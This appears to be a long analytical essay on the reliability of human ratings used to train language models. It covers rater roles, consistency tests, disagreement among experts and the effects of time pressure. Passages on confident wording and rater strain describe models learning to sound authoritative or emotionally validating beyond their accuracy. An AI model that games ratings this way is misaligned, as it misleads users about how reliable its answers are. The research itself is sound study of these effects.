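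One Lily guide instructs contractors to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. A Lily contractor who sees a request about a neighbour's door can therefore pass it on, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to weigh harm against helpfulness within a single ranking. If escalated tasks leave the normal queue, Lily scores will contain little information about how the model handles dangerous requests, so a high average will be weak evidence that it is safe.

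The reports seem to conflict on accuracy. The guide Cox quotes requires an excellent reply to "provide helpful and accurate assistance". Yet Tom's Hardware reports that the project doesn't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team probably does. Both can be true if the guide describes an ideal reply while Lily contractors judge only the parts of it that a reader can see. Their scores would then measure accuracy only where errors are obvious. A contractor who knows nothing about locks might give B the same 6 as A, because both are clear, natural and on topic. The damage would depend on how OpenAI combines these scores with any separate fact checks.

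One contractor complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another. If OpenAI tightens the rule on warmth, a reply that earned a 6 one week might earn a 4 the next, and pooling the two weeks would combine scores given under different rules. When rules contradict each other, each contractor must choose which to follow, and the score depends partly on that choice. The complaint is one person's account. The details about the scale and accuracy are less certain than Cox's quotations from the guides, because they come from outlets retelling his report.

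Working conditions also limit what guidelines can achieve. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a 2025 Guardian report on the contractors who rate Google's AI products, one of whom described pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. That is long enough to notice a patronising tone, but often too short to check a medical claim or test a program. More time would not help much if raters don't know the subject well enough to tell a good source from a bad one. Raters told to reward accuracy can then end up rewarding answers that only sound accurate.

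### What raters are for

Developers' reasons for selecting raters who agree with them, or for giving raters detailed rules, are only good ones if they fit what the raters' judgements are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they supply information about something independent of the designers, such as whether a statement is true or what the public finds offensive. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population.

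| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable raters | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample if the question is what the public thinks | A random or representative sample of the population |
| Typical question | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
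| How to check the work | Compare it with the designers' labels, or raters with one another | For facts, compare raters with one another | Agreement is not a suitable test |
| What disagreement means | Noise | For facts, some raters are wrong; for public opinion, the split is itself the finding | A dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

**Extension** favours long guidelines with many worked examples, because raters have to guess what the designers would have thought about any case left out. Designers can also overrule raters freely, since the raters' goal is to match the designers' view. But raters can't correct the designers. If the designers wrongly believe that B's steps open the lock, a perfect rater will mark B as correct, and a check against the designers' labels will count that rating as right. This objection is weaker for tone, where the developer may legitimately choose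 a house style and there is no external fact to get wrong.

**Evidence** calls for guidelines that are precise about the question but leave the answer open. They should define an error and state whether raters may look things up, but they shouldn't suggest which answer is right. The main objection is that raters may not have the evidence. Coyne notes that taking the majority view on a factual question may be defensible by reasoning that goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of n raters is right (for odd n) is

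P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. But suppose a well-written error fools most people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 11 is then right just 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. The remedy is to find raters who know the subject.

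**Authority** requires guidelines that explain what is at stake and let raters weigh the values themselves. If designers dictate how much harmlessness counts, they take back the decision they claim to have given raters. Coyne considers the objection that raters can't have independent authority because designers set up the process and raters answer to them. He replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them to operate independently, and that developers could do the same.

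Coyne's reply shows that such authority is possible, but existing rater pools may not have it. By his account, the raters must be a random or representative group, and the designers must consent to their role. InstructGPT's raters had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%. They were hardly representative of ChatGPT's later users, or of any one country's public. Authority also has no bearing on facts, such as whether B's steps open the lock.

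InstructGPT combined elements of all three roles. Selecting raters for their agreement with the researchers fits extension, and asking whether an answer contains accurate information fits evidence. Asking raters which answer they would prefer to receive is closer to authority, because it relies on their own preferences. The resulting ranking therefore doesn't show whether a choice reflects company policy, a fact the rater knew, or the rater's own wishes.

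### Detailed rules or the rater's own judgement

Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined for its raters in 2022, while Meta wrote separate helpfulness and safety guidelines for Llama 2. The argument for leaving raters free is that people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one, so written rules may leave out some of what they recognise. The drawback is that each rater then decides privately how much each quality counts.

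A small calculation shows what this does to the data. Suppose raters agree that A, for a lock of unknown ownership, deserves 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while C deserves 4 and 10. If a rater gives helpfulness a weight w and harmlessness the rest, the totals are

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

C: 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w

A rater picks A if w is greater than 8/14, or about 0.57. If the guidelines set w at 0.3, every rater picks C. If they leave w open, and the raters' weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, then 57% pick A and 43% pick C. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices would score A about 0.29 points higher than C. The raters agreed completely on the quality of both answers and differed only in how they weighted them, but the gap looks like a slight difference in quality.

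Detailed rules avoid this problem by fixing the weight for everyone, but that weight may be wrong. The rules also leave gaps, as the guess about who owns the lock shows. Adding rules to close the gaps makes contradictions more likely, and contractors have to keep up with every revision. The best level of detail therefore depends on the question.

Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and choosing the rater's role for each. In the lock example, a locksmith could judge whether the steps work, given a precise question and no hint about the answer. A trained contractor could check the tone against a detailed style guide. A representative panel could decide how much risk of burglary to accept in order to help people who have lost their keys. This would cost more than collecting a single score from 1 to 7, and somebody would still have to decide how to combine the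 three results. But that decision would be explicit, and a developer could change it without having the answers rated again.

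## Whether ratings measure the quality the guidelines name

Splitting a rater's task into dimensions, as Coyne recommends, only helps if the ratings on each dimension measure the quality it is named after. This is a question of construct validity. Psychologists use "construct" to mean something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or helpfulness. A thermometer can be checked in boiling water, but there is no similar reference point for helpfulness, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers look at whether people give the same rating twice, whether rewording the question changes it, and whether the ratings predict what people do.

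### Three readings of "helpful"

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes three raters. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. Suppose they judge three replies to someone who writes, "I've locked myself out of my shed again and I feel so stupid." The scores are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

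| Reply | "Informative" rater | "Supportive" rater | "Actionable" rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the lock works | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Says it happens to everyone | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Suggests a spare key, then a locksmith | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.7 |

Each rater might give exactly the same scores next week, but the winning reply still depends on who the raters are. The practical reply has the highest average now. If a second "supportive" rater with the same scores as the first replaced the "informative" one, the reassuring reply would win with an average of 5.3. If a developer hired only "supportive" raters like these, they would agree perfectly, and their "helpfulness" scores would be a good measure of emotional support.

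Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. It is easy to mistake this for a difference in values. Two raters with different values can both understand "safe" as a low risk of burglary but disagree about how much risk to accept so that people who have lost their keys can get help. Because they understand the question the same way, their disagreement is evidence about what people want.

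A developer could tell the two apart by asking raters to score information, support and next steps separately. If the raters agree on all three scores, their disagreement was at least partly about what the word meant. If they agree on the scores and still prefer different replies, they want different things from an assistant. A developer could address the first problem with a clearer question, and the second with a vote or with models that suit different users.

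### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research, starting with a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Later experiments showed that people also form opinions during the survey, so their choices can depend on whether they read "90% survival rate" or "10% mortality rate".

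From this research they derive four kinds of response:

| Kind | Where the rating comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The form requires an answer | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Opinion built on the spot | Whatever stands out at that moment | The rating changes with the wording | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
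| Artefact of the instrument | Confusion about the task or careless reading | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude or taste, though perhaps an unsettled one | The rating is stable over time and across wordings | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

They propose four diagnostics to sort responses into these kinds. The first shows raters the same item again later, and the second rewords it without changing its meaning. The third swaps the order of the two answers, and the fourth compares a rater's positions on different items that involve the same value. For repeated items, a rater's consistency is

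consistency = (repeated items where the two scores differ by at most τ) / (all repeated items)

where τ is a tolerance, such as 15 points on a 100-point scale. In comparisons, where the rater can only pick A or B, a score near 0.5 is what coin tossing would produce.

All three readers of "helpful" could pass the repetition test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect raters who reliably apply their own interpretation. To find such raters, they suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups.

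The main objection is that reward models already allow for inconsistency. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions built on the spot. But a rater who is torn between two good answers and one who has no opinion can both choose each answer half the time. The formula gives the answers equal scores in both cases, though only the first rater has told the developer anything about values.

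### The tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first diagnostic to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model replies on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. There were 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers classified them by hand:

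- 25 showed no real opinion. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- 14 showed an opinion built on the spot. A neutral reply to the question whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- 4 were artefacts. A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
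- 1 was a genuine but unsettled preference, about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

The labels are the researchers' interpretations of the raters' scores. The researchers chose them partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, "no real opinion". The greeting's scores may also partly reflect confusion about the scale. A rater with the same opinion both times might give 50 for "nothing special" one day and 100 for "nothing wrong" the next, though the score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

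The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar PRISM items had scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix reports 55% for a pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which a rater would have good reason to score differently.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words, which allowed a test of whether wording affected the ratings.

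| Request | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, individual raters changed their scores a lot, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so averaging the scores of many raters would help. The two reactor prompts differed by 15 points on average, and one rater gave them 100 and 0. Adding raters would not remove that average gap.

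This is an error only if the two prompts really are equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could see the second as a misguided engineering question. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent validation would strengthen the result.

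### What the filter removes

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If inconsistent raters are just careless, this suggests that their ratings have distorted many safety judgements. But the filter uses a different measure from the diagnostics above.

PluriHarms raters didn't see the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

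inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random sets of that rater's scores

They used only themes in which the rater had scored at least five prompts. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that preferences may be weak or absent. But different prompts on one theme can deserve different scores.

Suppose two raters score five prompts about weapons, and the expected variance is 1,200 for both. The first considers any question about weapons dangerous and gives scores of 95, 95, 90, 100 and 95. The variance of these scores is 10, so its ratio to the expected variance is 0.01. The second thinks only two of the prompts would help an attacker and gives 10, 90, 20, 85 and 15. The variance is 1,274, and the ratio is 1.06. The second rater might give exactly the same scores next month, but this measure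 doesn't distinguish this rater from someone answering at random.

So the filter could remove people with real views, including those who judge each prompt on its details. In their wording analysis, for example, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one question about student records more harmful than another, and raters did, by an average of 23 points. A rater who makes such distinctions gets a higher inconsistency ratio.

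This may also explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm ratings. Someone who considers a whole theme dangerous will give uniformly high scores, while a more permissive rater may save high scores for the worst prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating, which they interpret as unstable raters being biased towards permissiveness. The data are consistent with that interpretation, but also with a disagreement between strict and selective raters.

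The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how 18.6% follows from these counts. It also gives no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would probably flip some close verdicts as well.

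Demographic, ideological and psychological variables predicted almost none of the inconsistency. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't mainly remove a particular social group, but people with an unusual view of harm need not share a demographic. Repeating items would be a better test, because it would fail a careless rater but not the selective rater in the example. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would cost $250 in a $5,000 project with 10,000 annotations. They leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting reward models.

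### Changing the task format

If raters had a fixed opinion of each answer, it shouldn't matter much whether they score answers one at a time or choose between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 graduate students and 720 prompts, each with two answers, drawn equally from the "helpful" and "harmless" parts of Anthropic's dataset. The students scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better of the two and rated how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

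Neither scoring answers nor comparing them directly produced clearly better agreement. The two students' agreement on the better answer had a kappa of 0.38 when the researchers worked out the winner from the scores and 0.40 when the students chose directly. This counts against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

The same student's labels in the two formats correlated at only 0.55 and gave the same result (A, B or a tie) for 60% of items. The items that caused strong disagreement mostly differed between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different qualities, or different aspects of one. However, no student did the same format twice, so some of the mismatch may come from students' scores varying from week to week.

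*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much closer match in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement. Raters scored both answers on several attributes, using five-point scales. In the same task, they then chose between the answers on a scale that ran from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie.

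| | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 33 students, two per item | Contractors, usually three to five per item |
| Items | 720 pairs of answers | 7,118 pairs left after filtering |
| Timing | Formats at separate times, in a different order | Scores first, then the choice, in one task |
| Labels compared | One rater's | Combined over several raters |
| Correlation between formats | 0.55 | 0.90 |

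The studies don't contradict each other. A contractor who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 has an obvious reason to choose the first. Combining several raters' judgments also removes much of the individual noise. The 0.90 therefore shows that the formats agree when raters use both in the same sitting, which is a weaker test than using them weeks apart.

Even so, the choices contained information that the scores had missed. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But the raters had to pick a winner, so they may have formed some of these preferences only because they had to choose.

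Wang and colleagues show how much filtering can raise an agreement figure. Their raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs without an overall winner. This filtering may well remove mistakes, but it would also remove the judgement of a well-informed rater who disagreed with three others, and kappa would rise in both cases.

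Training reward models on scores or on choices made little difference. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two answers, the best model trained on scores alone got 93.0 and the best trained on choices alone got 92.7. Training the first model further on the choices gave 93.7.

### Asking experts

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiring experts solves these problems, using three certified psychiatrists. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or obsessive behaviour. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, from 1 to 5.

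Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

A value of 1 means that all the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers. All eight values were below 0.40, which is conventionally considered poor.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
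|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD. Their ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914. They seem to have answered both questions from one overall impression of risk, so a form with eight labels may measure fewer than eight qualities.

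In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a cold but safe answer would make people close the chat and not seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context and a model's lack of information about the user. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion wouldn't remove it.

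The ratings for "boundaries" are their main example. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), and said that a high score required the model to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but this is close to C's rate for all answers, so A's score hardly helps predict C's.

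This looks a lot like the three readings of "helpful". A clearer form could have separate questions for whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, which any careful reader can check, and whether it should have to. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question and disagree on the second. Jafari and colleagues are right that discussion can't settle the second without someone giving up a defensible view. But the very low ICC for "boundaries" combines both questions, which better wording could at least separate.

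Some of the low agreement also reflects differences in strictness. Averaged over all eight qualities, rater A gave 4.19 and rater C gave 3.64. This version of the ICC falls when one rater is stricter throughout, even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order. Having raters compare answers instead of scoring them would avoid that part of the problem. It is harder to tell whether C was also strict about harm, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on the harm scales in one place and higher numbers as meaning more harm in another.

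The study had only three psychiatrists, and each rated every answer once, so it can't show whether they would give the same ratings again. But it does show that qualified people with a shared rubric can fail to reach a common standard. Psychiatry is a hard case because, as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Experts are most useful where their knowledge lets them check an answer, as when a locksmith tries response B's steps and sees that the lock stays shut.

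### Time pressure, random choices and AI assistance

Even a good question measures little if raters don't have time to answer it properly, which is a risk with ten-minute limits like the one a Google contractor described. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and suggest pay that doesn't penalise careful work. When performance metrics are unclear, raters may also suspect that their employer checks them against the majority. They then have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which raises agreement without adding evidence about quality.

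Raters who choose at random do limited damage. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and a fifth of all raters choose at random. A still wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of comparisons, though the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. Repeating comparisons also makes these raters fairly easy to detect. Over 20 repeated comparisons, a rater choosing at random has only a 0.6% chance of matching at least 16 of their earlier choices.

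Raters who ask a chatbot are a bigger problem because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose careful raters prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one 60% of the time, but 30% of raters paste both into a chatbot that always picks the long one. The correct answer's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so most ratings now favour the wrong answer. The raters using the chatbot would pass a repetition test and agree with one another. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest this concern is realistic. The language models they used as raters generally agreed with each other more than humans did, but correlated only moderately with the humans' choices and agreed poorly on how much better the winner was. If raters secretly use AI, agreement could rise while the labels become a worse record of human judgement.

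Stress and fatigue might also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47, and the gap in reward becomes 0.12. Training can amplify this gap. In the idealised case they analyse, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

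These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about raters who compare answers. They propose an audit to check whether models' replies to distressed users are unusually validating compared with replies to neutral questions.

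Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would apply the audit to three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, with 200 prompts and five replies to each. The pilot would test only whether the audit's measures work. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a clear result wouldn't show that strain had changed human judgements. They say researchers would need companies' records of individual raters over time to show that, or controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

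## Usefulness and correctness

An answer is correct if its statements are true and its solutions work, and useful if it serves the purpose of the person who asked. Developers collect helpfulness scores to measure usefulness, but only the person who uses the answer finds out whether it helps. Even a careful rater with plenty of time has to predict this from the text, so an answer that only looks helpful can get the same score as one that helps.

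### One quality without the other

If someone asks how to open a lock without its key, a model could reply that many door locks contain a row of spring-loaded pins. That is true, but it doesn't help the person open the lock. Answer B from the lock example confidently gives steps that don't work, but a rater who can't try them may well prefer it to answer D, which says that the model doesn't know.

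Usefulness depends more on correctness for some requests than for others. Steps for opening a lock are almost useless if they are wrong, an essay with one wrong date is still somewhat useful, and correctness hardly applies to a birthday poem. Even perfect ratings of correctness and usefulness would therefore show some correlation, which would vary with the mix of prompts.

People may like answers that contain errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These two figures don't show how many of the preferred answers contained errors.

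### Which errors lower the overall score

Hosking and colleagues tested what a single overall score captures by having one group of people look for errors and another give the scores. They used 900 texts, most of them written by four language models from 2023 and the rest by people. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the way raters reacted to errors is more likely to still apply.

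One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer had any of ten faults:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering impossible actions
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The second group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then looked for weights that would predict the second group's scores from the first group's marks:

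score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of an answer without faults, and each e is 1 if the answer has that fault and 0 if not. Each w is the number of points the fault takes off the predicted score. The researchers used lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets the weight of a weak predictor to exactly zero.

Six of the ten faults kept a weight above zero. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would therefore be penalized more for declining a reasonable request than for answering it with a false statement, which would encourage it to guess.

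The four faults with zero weight were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of answers. Harmful content was one of them, so the result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to harm. The low weight of factual errors may also understate how much raters care about facts. Raters agreed strongly about which answers were refusals (0.94 after correcting for chance) but less about factual errors (0.64), and inconsistent marks predict scores less well, which pulls the weight towards zero. Raters also can't penalise an error they haven't noticed.

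### One impression on several scores

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a model's answer to the prompt with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They rightly marked it as less relevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. Moving a text to another prompt doesn't change its facts, and the researchers had instructed raters to judge facts regardless of the request.

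Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters form an early opinion of an answer and let it influence every later question. The factual marks may have changed for a legitimate reason, since the meaning of a text can depend on the question. "Boil it for ten minutes", for example, is good advice for eggs but not for milk. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which a reader can judge without seeing the prompt, so the halo effect is probably at least part of the cause. The marks for repetition, refusal and format stayed about the same.

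### Confident wording

Raters might also trust an answer because of how it sounds. To test this, the researchers generated another 1,500 answers from five models with hidden instructions about style. Some asked for an authoritative or uncertain tone, and others for complex or simple language. Because the instructions could change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each error type.

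| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The percentages exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when models had to sound uncertain. The researchers found factual errors in about eleven times as many authoritative answers as the raters did, but in fewer than twice as many uncertain answers. Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had nearly the highest error rate by the researchers' count. Complex language had little effect on how raters judged factual accuracy.

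The researchers' own rates are rough. They had 300 answers spread over five instructions, at most 60 each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But small labelling errors can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. One likely cause is that raters had too little time. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but were paid £0.60 for a pair of answers. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

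More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction is unclear, since raters may perceive an answer as confident because they already think it is good. Their form adds to this problem because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and persuasiveness is close to a judgement of quality. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher than normal ones, and those written to sound uncertain scored lowest, though the extra refusals may explain part of that.

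Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than other models with similar scores. This could mean that training on human preferences increases assertiveness faster than quality. However, the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Cohere's Command 52B got good scores with less assertive answers, so a model doesn't have to sound certain for people to rate its answers well.

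### Scores after an error check

The raters who marked errors then gave an overall score. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues compare these scores with those from the group that never saw the list of errors. For almost every type of error, the scores from raters who had checked for it followed the error marks more closely. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that the checklist changed what raters cared about.

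If asking raters about factual errors before asking for a score makes them give correctness more weight, a developer could use such a checklist for that purpose. But this comparison can't establish that effect, because the people who marked the errors also gave the primed scores, while different people gave the other scores. Someone who wrongly believes that an answer contains a false date will mark the error and lower the score, so the marks and primed scores would tend to agree even if the checklist had no effect on raters' priorities. A cleaner test would show a third group the checklist, have them score answers without marking anything, and compare their scores with other people's marks.

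The models' average scores are weak evidence of a real change. Without the checklist, Falcon 40B came first with 3.79 and MPT 30B second with 3.76, but with it MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. MPT's answers had slightly more factual errors but fewer faults of format and relevance, which are easy to count with a checklist. The checklist may therefore have drawn attention to the faults that were easiest to find.

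### The HelpSteer scores

Another approach is to collect a separate score for each quality from the same rater. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, did this at the chip company NVIDIA because they worried that models trained on overall preferences would learn to write long answers. About 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness**: how useful the answer is overall.
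- **Correctness**: whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the instruction required.
- **Coherence**: whether it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity**: whether a child could follow it or it takes an expert.
- **Verbosity**: how wordy or detailed it is for what the person asked.

A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues released a second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, with 21,362 answers to more conversational prompts. This time several people from a pool of about 1,000 scored each answer. In both datasets, helpfulness correlated far more strongly with correctness than with the other attributes.

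| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, calculated by squaring the correlation between the two scores. Adding the other three attributes raises the share to only 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%.

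This looks like the opposite of what Hosking and colleagues found, but the studies measured correctness differently. In Hosking and colleagues' study, one group marked false statements and another gave the scores. In the HelpSteer datasets, the same person scored both helpfulness and correctness, and the correctness scale covers more than facts.

### Three explanations for the correlation

The HelpSteer2 paper suggests that correctness drives usefulness. Nearly all the newer answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so raters had less reason to mark them down for anything else. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways that would also raise the correlation. HelpSteer2 combines several raters' scores, which reduces noise. Its scores are also more spread out, and the researchers and their vendor discarded about half the annotations, many because raters disagreed.

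A training experiment with the first dataset gives this explanation some support and suggests that the correctness and helpfulness scores aren't interchangeable. Wang and colleagues trained a model on all the HelpSteer attributes, then repeated the training with one attribute left out at a time. Without the correctness scores, the model's result on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10. Without the helpfulness scores, it fell to 7.17, but the result on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1% to 57.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

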